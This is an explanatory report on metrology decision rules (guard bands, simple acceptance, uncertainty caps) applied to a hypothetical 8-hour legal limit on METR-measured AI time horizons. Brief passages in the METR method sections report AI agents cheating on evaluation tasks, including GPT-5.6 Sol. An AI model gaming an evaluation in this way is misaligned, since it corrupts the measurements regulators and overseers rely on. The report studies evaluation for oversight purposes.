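# Guard bands and decision rules for AI time horizons near a legal limit

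## Limits, uncertainty and decision rules in metrology

Metrology is the science of measurement. One of its practical branches is conformity assessment, which determines whether a product, process or person meets a stated requirement. The requirement is often a numerical limit, such as the maximum mercury content of waste water or the maximum weight of a vehicle. An inspector measures the property, compares the result with the limit and decides whether the requirement is met.

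Compliance is hard to judge when a result lies close to the limit, because every measurement carries some error. A water sample that measures just under the limit for mercury may contain slightly too much, and one that measures just over may be lawful. Metrologists have written rules for this situation that fix in advance how much doubt the inspector will tolerate, and on which side of the limit.

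A law that limited the capabilities of AI systems would meet the same difficulty. Such a law might use the time horizon, which is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which a statistical model predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. As a hypothetical example, the law might set an upper limit of 8 hours. If evaluators estimate a new model's time horizon at 7 hours but acknowledge that the true figure could easily be 5 or 10, someone has to decide whether the model complies.

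### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from JCGM 106, a 2012 guide by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes the same text under the title *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. Usually nobody can observe it directly. JCGM 106 gives the example of a steel gauge block, which workshops use as a standard of length. An inspector closes a micrometer on the ends of the block, reads it, and infers the length with a model that allows for thermal expansion and the micrometer's calibration. The result is a measured value, y, and a statement of its uncertainty.

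A probability distribution describes what the metrologist knows about the measurand (the quantity being measured) after the measurement. Its standard deviation is the standard uncertainty, u. The expanded uncertainty, U, is a multiple of u, normally 2u. If the distribution is normal (a bell curve), the interval from y − 2u to y + 2u, where y is the measured value, has a probability of about 95% of containing the true value.

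The tolerance limit, T, applies to the true value. For example, a waste-water rule that allows at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre limits the actual concentration in the water. The acceptance limit, A, applies to the measured value. An inspector compares the reading with A to pass or fail the sample. In everyday practice the two limits are often equal. When they differ, the interval between them is the guard band, and for an upper limit its width is w = T − A.

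With T at the invented 8 hours, a regulator who passed only models that measured 6 hours or less would be using a guard band 2 hours wide. In JCGM 106 w is positive when A lies inside the permitted range, as it does here, and negative when A lies beyond T. The formal definition in ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) takes the absolute value instead, so the sign disappears. (ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, was the global association of the bodies that accredit laboratories.)

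A decision rule is a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. Setting A is the most common way to write one.

### The probability that an item conforms

Call the measurand Y, and let g(η) be the probability density that describes it after the measurement, where η runs over its possible values. With one upper limit, an item conforms if Y is no greater than T. The conformance probability is therefore the area under g up to the limit:

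p = Pr(Y ≤ T) = ∫ g(η) dη, from −∞ to T.

If g is a normal density with mean y and standard deviation u, the substitution t = (η − y)/u turns it into the standard normal density, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The upper end of the integral, η = T, becomes t = (T − y)/u. Hence

p = Φ((T − y)/u),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is no greater than z. The quantity z = (T − y)/u is the distance from the measured value to the limit, counted in standard uncertainties. A measured value exactly on the limit gives z = 0 and p = 0.5. The probability that the item does not conform is 1 − p.

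The normal curve is an approximation that JCGM 106 derives from Bayes' theorem, which combines prior knowledge with the measurement result. When prior knowledge is weak and measurement errors are normal, the combined distribution is approximately normal and centred on the reading. Strong prior knowledge shifts the centre away from the reading, and y and u in the formula must then be the mean and standard deviation of the combined distribution.

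The guide's example is a Zener diode, an electronic component that starts to conduct in the reverse direction at a set breakdown voltage. The specification requires a breakdown voltage no greater than −5.40 V, meaning −5.40 V or further below zero. A measurement gives −5.47 V with u = 0.05 V. Then z = (−5.40 + 5.47)/0.05 = 1.40 and p = Φ(1.40) = 0.92, so the diode has a 92% chance of meeting its specification. JCGM 106 also has a short table for finding the margin needed to reach a chosen probability.

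| Wanted conformance probability | Margin needed, in standard uncertainties (z) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.28 |
| 95% | 1.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 |

The acceptance limit for a given probability of conformity is A = T − zu. A buyer who wants 90% assurance on each diode sets A at −5.40 − 1.28 × 0.05 = −5.464 V, so the diode at −5.47 V passes. A buyer who wants 95% sets A at −5.482 V, so the same diode fails, and both decisions are valid. ILAC says in its guidance that conformity depends on the decision rule, so it expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures.

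The uncertainty of a time horizon is better described as a factor than as a number of hours either way, so u is in natural-log units and the formula becomes p = Φ((ln T − ln y)/u). Suppose a model is measured at 6 hours against the hypothetical limit of 8 hours, with u = 0.3, which means that one standard uncertainty is a factor of about 1.35. Then z = ln(8/6)/0.3 = 0.96 and p = 0.83. If u is 0.6 instead, p drops to 0.68, and the chance that the model's horizon exceeds the limit nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%.

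Sometimes a laboratory publishes an interval without a distribution. If a 95% interval lies wholly below an upper limit, the conformance probability is at least 95%, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the interval straddles the limit, JCGM 106 allows no definite conclusion unless the shape is known.

### Shared risk, specific risk and global risk

A decision rule can falsely accept an item whose true value is beyond the limit, or falsely reject one whose true value is within it. Metrologists call the probability of false acceptance the consumer's risk, because that error usually harms whoever relies on the item. They call the probability of false rejection the producer's risk, because the producer loses a sale. Under a law on AI models, the public would bear the consumer's risk and the developer would bear the producer's risk.

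"Shared risk" is another name for simple acceptance, the decision rule that sets A equal to T. Under this rule, an item passes if its measured value respects the limit, with no margin. The literature explains the name in two ways. According to JCGM 106, the producer and user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. ILAC traces the name to the probability of error, which can reach 50% for a reading at the limit, whichever way the decision goes.

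"Specific" and "global", by contrast, are two ways of counting the risk that any rule carries, with or without a guard band.

Specific risk is the risk of a wrong decision about one item after it has been measured. For an accepted item the specific consumer's risk is 1 − p, and for a rejected item the specific producer's risk is p. The buyer who accepts the diode at −5.47 V takes an 8% risk that it is out of specification, and the stricter buyer who rejects it takes a 92% risk that it was good.

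Global risk is the probability that an item drawn at random from a process's output, before it is measured, will lead to a wrong decision. It depends on both the measurement and the process. If a factory rarely makes items near the limit, even a crude instrument leads to few errors. Calculating global risk requires a joint distribution of true and measured values.

The written definitions of global risk are less precise than the mathematics, and the resulting figures can differ widely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are beyond the limit, and an inspector accepts 900 items, including 27 of those 100. JCGM 106 computes the global consumer's risk as the probability that an item is both non-conforming and accepted, which is 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%. Its glossary defines the risk as the probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted, which could be read as 27 in 100, or 27%. ILAC's guidelines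 define it as the average probability that an accepted item is non-conforming, which could be read as 27 in 900, or 3%. Anyone who writes "a global risk of at most 2%" into a regulation ought to specify which fraction is meant.

The choice of decision rule is independent of whether risk is counted as specific or global. ILAC's worked examples combine the two in different ways, including simple acceptance with a specific risk of up to 50% and a guard band that holds the global risk to 2%. According to ILAC, an instrument that passes under a 2% global criterion may still carry a specific risk of false acceptance close to 50% if its reading falls near the limit. A regulator assessing a single model may therefore learn very little about that model from the 2% figure, which describes the regulator's long-run record.

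### The documents and their standing

This literature builds on the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM), which covers how to evaluate and state uncertainty. Seven international organisations prepared it in 1993, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). In 1997 the same seven created the JCGM, which took over the text, and ILAC later joined as an eighth member. JCGM 106, which the committee's Working Group 1 wrote, explains how to use a result in the GUM's form to decide whether to accept or reject an item. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the introduction to the current suite, lists JCGM 106 as the suite's future fourth part.

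The working group built on older engineering standards. It adapted its definition of a decision rule from B89.7.3.1, a 2001 guideline from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that also used the term "simple acceptance". ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting workpieces and measuring equipment, already included a default rule with a guard band. The working group added the explicit calculation of risk.

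ISO/IEC 17025:2017 sets the requirements that testing and calibration laboratories must meet for accreditation. Three of its clauses concern decision rules, and ILAC quotes all of them.

- Clause 3.7 defines a decision rule as one that describes how measurement uncertainty will be accounted for when a laboratory states conformity with a requirement.
- Clause 7.1.3 applies when a customer asks for a statement of conformity. The laboratory must then define the specification and the decision rule clearly, and it must agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one.
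- Clause 7.8.6 obliges the laboratory to document the rule, taking account of the level of risk that goes with it, and to report which results the statement covers, which specification they meet or fail, and which rule it applied.

These quotations come from ILAC-G8:09/2019, a guideline that explains to laboratories, assessors and regulators how to carry out the duties. It leaves the mathematics to JCGM 106.

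The standard requires a decision rule but does not prescribe a particular one. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, calls a conformity decision "worthless" if nobody considered measurement uncertainty at any stage. If a test standard states a limit but does not address uncertainty, the guidance requires the laboratory and its customer to add their own rule, such as simple acceptance with a cap on the expanded uncertainty. A statute that set only a limit of 8 hours would leave evaluators in the same position. Where legislation does specify a decision rule, ILAC holds that laboratories must follow it.

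Several of these documents have changed since JCGM 106 appeared, though the guide itself has not. In June 2026 BIPM's *JCGM Publications* still offered JCGM 106:2012 and the 2008 edition of the GUM. JCGM is preparing an amendment to the GUM. According to the minutes, JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025), Walter Bich, the convener of Working Group 1, told the committee in January 2025 that the main text handled strongly non-linear measurement models inconsistently. He expected little effect on routine calibration, and the committee had no plans for a comprehensive revision. By April 2026 the working group's page at BIPM listed a draft of the amendment among its circulation documents.

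The vocabulary from which JCGM 106 takes terms such as "measurand" is also changing. The 2025 minutes record slow progress between the two working groups on whether to define measurement uncertainty as "doubt". A new edition, JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has since appeared as JCGM 200:2026, though BIPM's June list still had the third edition.

JCGM 106 describes a superseded, stricter version of the ISO 14253-1 decision rule. In that version, the default guard band is the full expanded uncertainty, w = U = 2u, which keeps the specific risk of false acceptance to 2.3% at most. For the 2017 edition, ILAC gives w = 0.83U and a risk below 5%. In July 2024 UKAS still cited the 2017 editions of ISO 14253-1 and ISO/IEC 17025, and in 2019 ILAC cited the 2001 edition of the ASME guideline.

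ILAC completely replaced its guideline on decision rules in 2019. The 2009 version mainly presented guard bands, as Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules* explains, and the new one sets out simple acceptance just as clearly. ILAC no longer exists as a separate body, because a new organisation took over its role on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The ILAC website remains open for reference, according to SAC, Singapore's accreditation council.

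### Who chooses the limits

None of these documents gives the right acceptance limit for a given case, and the JCGM 106 working group did not think metrology could supply one. The guide's introduction describes the choice of tolerance and acceptance limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of departing from the intended quality, and puts a general treatment of such decisions outside its scope. The best acceptance limit can be calculated once someone has assigned a loss to each type of error, but those losses have to come from outside metrology. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) similarly treats evaluating uncertainty as a technical activity and selecting a decision rule as a business decision that involves costs.

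In commerce the division works smoothly because the people who choose the rule also bear much of the consequences. ILAC relies on this when it writes that the recipients of a conformity statement specify the rule and take the risk. This reasoning does not apply to a safety law. If a developer commissioned the measurement of its own model, it would be the customer that agrees the rule with the laboratory under clause 7.1.3, and the harm from a false acceptance would fall on people who had no part in the agreement. Clause 7.1.3 makes an exception for rules that the specification already contains, so a legislature could write the decision rule into the law next to the limit.

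Even then, the rule would account only for measurement uncertainty. JCGM 106 notes that where food safety or the environment is at stake, the tolerance limit T may itself be uncertain, because the consequences of a wrong decision are hard to assess. It keeps that uncertainty strictly separate from measurement uncertainty and treats T as a fixed constant. A regulator who suspected that 8 hours was too generous would therefore have to lower T rather than increase u.

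## How an AI time horizon is estimated, and how wide its interval is

To apply any of these rules to an AI model, a regulator needs a measured value y and a standard uncertainty u. Most published time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, and METR has since expanded the task set and corrected the calculation.

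METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks. It measures each task's length by how long people take, not how long the agent takes, and records how often the agent succeeds. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR estimates the horizon from a curve fitted to those results.

### Tasks, human times and attempts

Time Horizon 1.1, a collection dating from January 2026, contains 228 tasks. METR (2026) added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, which raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, supplies 157 of the tasks. Five come from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that METR rates at 8 hours each. The other 66 are single software actions that take a person less than a minute.

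One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. Inferring the rules for converting data from one format to another and writing a program that applies them takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes about 8 hours. No task takes longer than 30 hours. Many tasks are variations of one another, and METR groups them into families of 1 to 20. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, counts 79 families.

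METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, on average, and times them on the tasks. It usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average taken on a log scale. If two people succeed in 1 hour and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long, whereas the ordinary mean would be 2.5 hours.

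When nobody has completed a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%, and they are concentrated among the longer ones. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR has measured lengths for only 96 of the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR had human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. A legal limit at 8 hours would therefore fall in a range where most task lengths are expert guesses.

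The agent, which is an AI model combined with software that gives it tools and runs it step by step, then attempts every task several times. Eight attempts per task is typical, although METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates, describes six. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a graded score, METR sets the passing threshold based on human performance. For HCAST the threshold is the score that the human testers were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the agent cheated, and how they score those can change the result considerably.

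### From success rates to a horizon

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. For a task of length t, the predicted probability of success is

p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Each agent has its own values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how fast success declines with length. Rearranging the formula gives

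ln(p/(1 − p)) = β ln(h/t).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, and it falls in a straight line as ln t rises.

METR chooses the h and β under which the observed passes and failures are most probable. It maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)),

where S is the share of attempts that succeeded and w is a weight equal to one over the square root of the size of the task's family. In a family of 16 tasks each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks. Equal weights for all tasks would make it count as 16, and equal weights for all families would make it count as 1.

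With h and β in hand, the horizon for any other success rate p follows from solving the formula for t:

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's corrected results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, give a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.59. If a law limited "the time horizon" to 8 hours without naming a success rate, this model would be over the limit at 50% success and far under it at 80%.

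The 80% figure uses the same h and β, so it is not an independent measurement. Horizons at very high success rates cannot be measured for now. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each level of length.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. When an agent succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

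### How the bootstrap produces an interval

METR's estimate of the horizon would have been different if it had written a different 228 tasks. METR estimates how different with a bootstrap, a standard technique that imitates repeating a study by redrawing from the data already collected.

In each round, a program draws 79 families at random from the original 79, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then redraws the tasks within each chosen family, and the attempts within each task, in the same way. Finally, it recalculates the weights, fits h and β again and stores the new h. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 rounds. The published 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the stored horizons.

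The order of the draws matters because tasks in a family resemble one another, so an agent that is good at one is probably good at the rest. Treating the tasks as unrelated would overstate the evidence and make the interval too narrow.

Repeated attempts at the same task add even less. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve. METR describes the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5, which always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent a hundred times on each task would do little to narrow its interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the collection.

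A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and it recalculated its results without the roughly 15% that are public. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done unusually well on the five RE-Bench tasks. An evaluator applying an 8-hour limit could have reached opposite conclusions from these two selections of tasks, both of which are defensible.

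The errors also run in the same direction for different models. Kwa and colleagues explain that if a collection happens to contain easy tasks, it raises the horizon of every model that attempts it. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single horizon, which helps METR measure the rate of progress. These comparisons are less useful to a regulator with a fixed limit, because an unrepresentative collection could put several models on the wrong side of the limit at once.

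The interval describes how the estimate would vary over other draws of tasks. An early result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR explains that 2.5% of the time, it would happen to draw tasks hard enough for its code to return less than 1 hour 49 minutes. The conformance probability in JCGM 106 instead needs a distribution for the true horizon. The bootstrap distribution is a reasonable approximation of this only when the evaluator knew little about the model beforehand, and it leaves out some errors, such as mistakes in the human times.

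### Why the uncertainty belongs on a log scale

METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction. For a 4-hour estimate, that means an interval from 2 to 8 hours, which extends 2 hours below the estimate and 4 hours above it. On a log scale these distances are equal, since ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 8 − ln 4 ≈ 0.69.

The curve contains ln t and ln h rather than t and h, so an error in the log-odds of success shifts ln h by that error divided by β. An error of a given size therefore multiplies or divides the horizon by the same factor, whether the horizon is 5 minutes or 5 hours.

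Stating a time horizon's uncertainty as plus or minus a number of hours can imply a negative time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A symmetric interval of the same width around 12 hours would start at minus 18 hours.

If the distribution is normal on the log scale, a 95% interval covers 1.96 standard uncertainties on either side of the centre, or 3.92 in total. Hence

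u = ln(upper/lower)/3.92.

An interval that extends a factor of 2 in each direction gives u = ln(4)/3.92 = 0.35. For GPT-5, METR published a horizon of 214 minutes with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes, so u = ln(480/117)/3.92 = 0.36. For Opus 4.5, the horizon is 320 minutes and the interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so u = 0.37.

METR's estimates for two stronger models are less precise. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours.

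The table also lists "u down", which is ln(y/lower)/1.96 and uses only the part of the interval below the published horizon y, and "u up", which is ln(upper/y)/1.96 and uses only the part above it. The two would be equal if the interval were symmetric around y on a log scale.

| AI model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | u | u down | u up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
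| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 5–40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–66 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before the March correction. A 20% cut, the largest METR reported, would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256. The Opus 4.6 horizon includes the correction.

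### Why the intervals are skewed even in logs

In every row the upper part of the interval is wider than the lower part, and the difference is largest for the strongest models. This is partly because the horizon h, in hours, satisfies ln h = a/β, where a is the log-odds of success on one-hour tasks and β is the slope. If a is well established, underestimating β raises ln h by more than overestimating β by the same amount lowers it.

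The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of about 81% at one hour, so a is about 1.48. With β = 0.59, the horizon is 12 hours. If a stayed the same, raising β by 20% would shorten the horizon to about 8 hours (a factor of 1.5), and lowering β by 20% would lengthen it to about 22 hours (a factor of almost 1.9).

METR has too few long tasks to estimate the slope precisely. The same curve predicts that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 37% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the collection, so the data stop well before the curve nears zero. The upper ends of the intervals for Sol, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview lie beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the collection "nearly saturated", meaning that the best agents already pass most of it. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

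Adding long tasks narrows the interval. On the original 170 tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which gives u = 0.62. Time Horizon 1.1 had about twice as many tasks of 8 hours or more, and u fell to 0.37.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones. All the intervals in the table predate this update.

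### An invented limit of 8 hours

No law, bill, treaty draft or company safety framework appears to set a numerical limit on time horizons. However, Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that many leading AI developers had promised to use measurements of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. Nguyen and Fithian write that the time-horizon graph also helped to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

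The 8-hour limit on the 50% horizon therefore remains hypothetical, but it makes a useful test because the published estimates fall on both sides of it. The estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are below 8 hours, and those for Sol and Mythos Preview are above. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Sol contain the limit. GPT-5's interval ends at exactly 8 hours, and Mythos Preview's starts at 8.5 hours.

Ignoring the skew changes the conformance probability for GPT-5. The single symmetric u of 0.36 gives z = ln(480/214)/0.36 = 2.24, and so a 1.2% probability that its horizon exceeds 8 hours. But 480 minutes is the upper end of the interval, so 2.5% of the bootstrap horizons are above it, about twice that probability.

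For a model above the limit, the formula errs in the opposite direction. With Mythos Preview's horizon estimated at 16 hours and u = 0.48, the formula gives a 7% probability that the true horizon is 8 hours or less. Fewer than 2.5% of the bootstrap horizons are that short, because the interval starts at 8.5 hours.

An evaluator with the stored bootstrap results can avoid both errors by counting. If 8,300 of 10,000 bootstrapped horizons are 8 hours or less, the conformance probability is 0.83, whatever the shape of the distribution. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders could do the same count for the models it has tested.

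An evaluator who has only the interval can substitute the one-sided values in the table, using "u up" if the limit is above the measured horizon and "u down" if it is below. This assumes that half of the bootstrap results fall on each side of the published figure. For Opus 4.5 the limit is above the measured horizon, so z = ln(480/320)/0.42 = 0.97 and the conformance probability is 0.83, compared with 0.86 using the symmetric u.

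## Taking the measured value at face value: simple acceptance

The most direct way to apply the invented 8-hour limit is simple acceptance, which compares the published horizon with the limit, ignoring the interval and using no guard band. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, so Claude Opus 4.5 passes and GPT-5.6 Sol fails.

### Why a regulator might choose it

A legislature could write the rule in one sentence: a model passes if its measured 50% time horizon is 8 hours or less. Anyone who can find the published figure can check the decision, and developers know what number they must not exceed.

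The rule also favours neither the public nor the developer. JCGM 106 explains that, with a single limit and a normal distribution, a measured value within the limit has a conformance probability of at least 50%, and a value beyond it has less. Simple acceptance therefore always picks the more probable answer. A guard band would protect either the public or the developer by raising the other's risk of a wrong decision, so a regulator who thought the two errors equally bad would have no reason to add one.

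The best argument for simple acceptance is consistency between laboratories. ILAC explains that when a laboratory subtracts a guard band based on its own uncertainty, a larger uncertainty leaves a smaller range of acceptable readings. Suppose two evaluators each want 95% assurance that a model is under 8 hours. One has u = 0.2 and must set its acceptance limit at 5.8 hours, while the other has u = 0.35 and must set it at 4.5 hours. A model that both measure at 5 hours passes with the first and fails with the second. Under simple acceptance, both evaluators use 8 hours as the limit. According to ILAC, regulators often handle uncertainty indirectly for this reason.

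### The risk near the limit

The rule's weakness is that the chance of error is 50% at the limit. How fast that chance falls farther from the limit depends on the measurement uncertainty u. The table gives the probability that a model that passed has a true horizon above 8 hours.

| Measured horizon | u = 0.17 | u = 0.35 | u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 hours | 22% | 35% | 41% |
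| 6 hours | 5% | 21% | 32% |
| 5 hours | 0.3% | 9% | 22% |
| 4 hours | under 0.1% | 2% | 12% |

METR's better intervals correspond to the middle column and its widest to the right-hand one. With u = 0.6, if a model's measured horizon is half the limit, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that its true horizon exceeds the limit. METR (2026) warns against taking its figures at face value, writing of the horizons it publishes with intervals, "we mean those error bars".

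Simple acceptance also gives some developers a reason to prefer an imprecise measurement. A model with a true horizon of 12 hours has about a 1% chance of measuring 8 hours or less when u is 0.17. The chance rises to 12% at u = 0.35 and 25% at u = 0.6. A developer who suspected its model was over the limit would do best with the least precise evaluator. It could also try several. If three evaluators with u = 0.35 used unrelated sets of tasks, the 12-hour model would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of them. A law could prevent this by naming the evaluator or counting every result.

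### Caps on the uncertainty

Metrologists rarely use simple acceptance without a further condition, usually a cap on the uncertainty. With such a cap, the inspector may compare the reading with the limit only if the uncertainty is small enough.

UKAS denies that simple acceptance on its own is a decision rule. In its guidance's example, the tolerance is ±1 and the reading is 0.5, so the item passes whatever the uncertainty u. If u is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. If u is 2, the conformance probability is 37%, and if u is 10, it is 8%. A customer who asks the laboratory to ignore uncertainty cannot be said to accept the risk, because nobody has calculated it. In UKAS's view, publishing the uncertainty next to the decision does not help either, since it had no influence on the decision.

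The example overstates the danger for a time horizon. A very uncertain measurement puts most of the probability outside a two-sided tolerance of ±1. With only an upper limit, the risk of a wrong pass cannot exceed 50% if the reading is within the limit and the distribution is symmetric on the log scale. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because under an uncapped rule the public cannot tell whether a given pass carries a risk of 2% or 45%.

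JCGM 106 illustrates the cap with an example from legal metrology, which covers measurements regulated by law. Suppose the law allows a measuring instrument an error of up to E_max in either direction. An inspector tests the instrument against a calibrated standard and accepts it if the measured error is no greater than E_max and the expanded uncertainty U of that measurement is no greater than E_max/3. For a scale with a permitted error of 3 grams, the inspector must know the scale's error to within 1 gram.

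The cap confines the serious risk to a narrow strip near the limit, though the risk at the limit itself is still 50%. If U were as large as E_max, only readings in about the central 10% of the permitted range would give 95% assurance of conformity. With U at a third of E_max, readings in about the central 73% do.

ILAC lists similar caps in OIML's recommendations for particular instruments. R76, on non-automatic weighing instruments, limits the error of the standard masses that inspectors use to one third of the maximum permissible error of the instrument under test, but for masses of the better accuracy classes, the one-third limit applies to their uncertainty. R117, on measuring systems for liquids other than water, requires the expanded uncertainty of the test to be less than one fifth of the maximum permissible error. ILAC's own model of a simple acceptance rule uses a cap of one third.

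UKAS compares a capped rule with a guard band for a material whose surface roughness must lie between 1.5 and 1.9. The capped rule limits u to 0.05, and the guard band is 2u, or 0.1, at each end. A sample that measures 1.8 passes under both rules, with a 2.3% risk that its true roughness is above 1.9. One that measures 1.85 fails under the guard band but passes under the capped rule, with a 16% risk. The capped rule rejects fewer samples, but the buyer takes on more risk from those that measure between 1.8 and 1.9.

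JCGM 106 describes another indirect method, the "accuracy method" of IEC Guide 115, which formalises the practice of electrotechnical laboratories. The laboratories use a well-characterised test, keep instrument errors, temperature and humidity within set bounds, and document their procedures and the competence of their staff. They then assume the remaining uncertainty is negligible and do not calculate it.

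For time horizons, the equivalent would be to fix the tasks, the agent software and the scoring. That would make results easier to repeat, but much of the procedure is already stable. When METR changed the software in which it runs its agents, it tested three models on its new tasks with both the old and new software. OpenAI's o3 went from 116 minutes to 119, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 57, and GPT-4o from 6 to 5. The change mattered more on the older tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Fixing the procedure would not remove the main source of uncertainty, which is the choice of tasks. Evaluators who all used the same 228 tasks would get similar results, but those results would be no closer to the true time horizon.

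A regulator could also allow for uncertainty when choosing the limit. ILAC notes that some test standards do this and then set the acceptance limit equal to the tolerance limit. A legislature worried about 16-hour horizons might set the limit at 8 hours, because measurements can be wrong by a factor of 2, and then apply simple acceptance at 8 hours. UKAS would want the reasoning written down, since it does not accept an unsupported claim that a standard already accounts for uncertainty. Anti-doping authorities keep a guard band but make it the same width for every laboratory, which also gives a uniform cut-off.

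### Ratio rules on a log scale

Laboratories often express a cap as a ratio, such as 4:1. ILAC defines the test uncertainty ratio (TUR) as the tolerance limit divided by the expanded uncertainty, TL/U. JCGM 106 prefers the measurement capability index,

C_m = (T_U − T_L)/(4u) = (T_U − T_L)/(2U),

where T_U and T_L are the upper and lower tolerance limits. For an instrument with a permitted error of ±E_max, both come to E_max/U, so a one-third cap means a ratio of at least 3.

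The TUR and C_m differ when the lower limit is zero. For a maximum of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre and U = 2.5, the TUR is 4:1 but C_m is 2. JCGM 106 warns that people sometimes define rules like "4:1" or "10 to 1" ambiguously or incompletely.

The ambiguity is worse for time horizons. If a model's measured time horizon is 8 hours and the interval extends a factor of 2 each way, the interval runs from 4 to 16 hours. The part below 8 hours is 4 hours wide, which gives a ratio of 2:1, and the part above is 8 hours wide, which gives 1:1.

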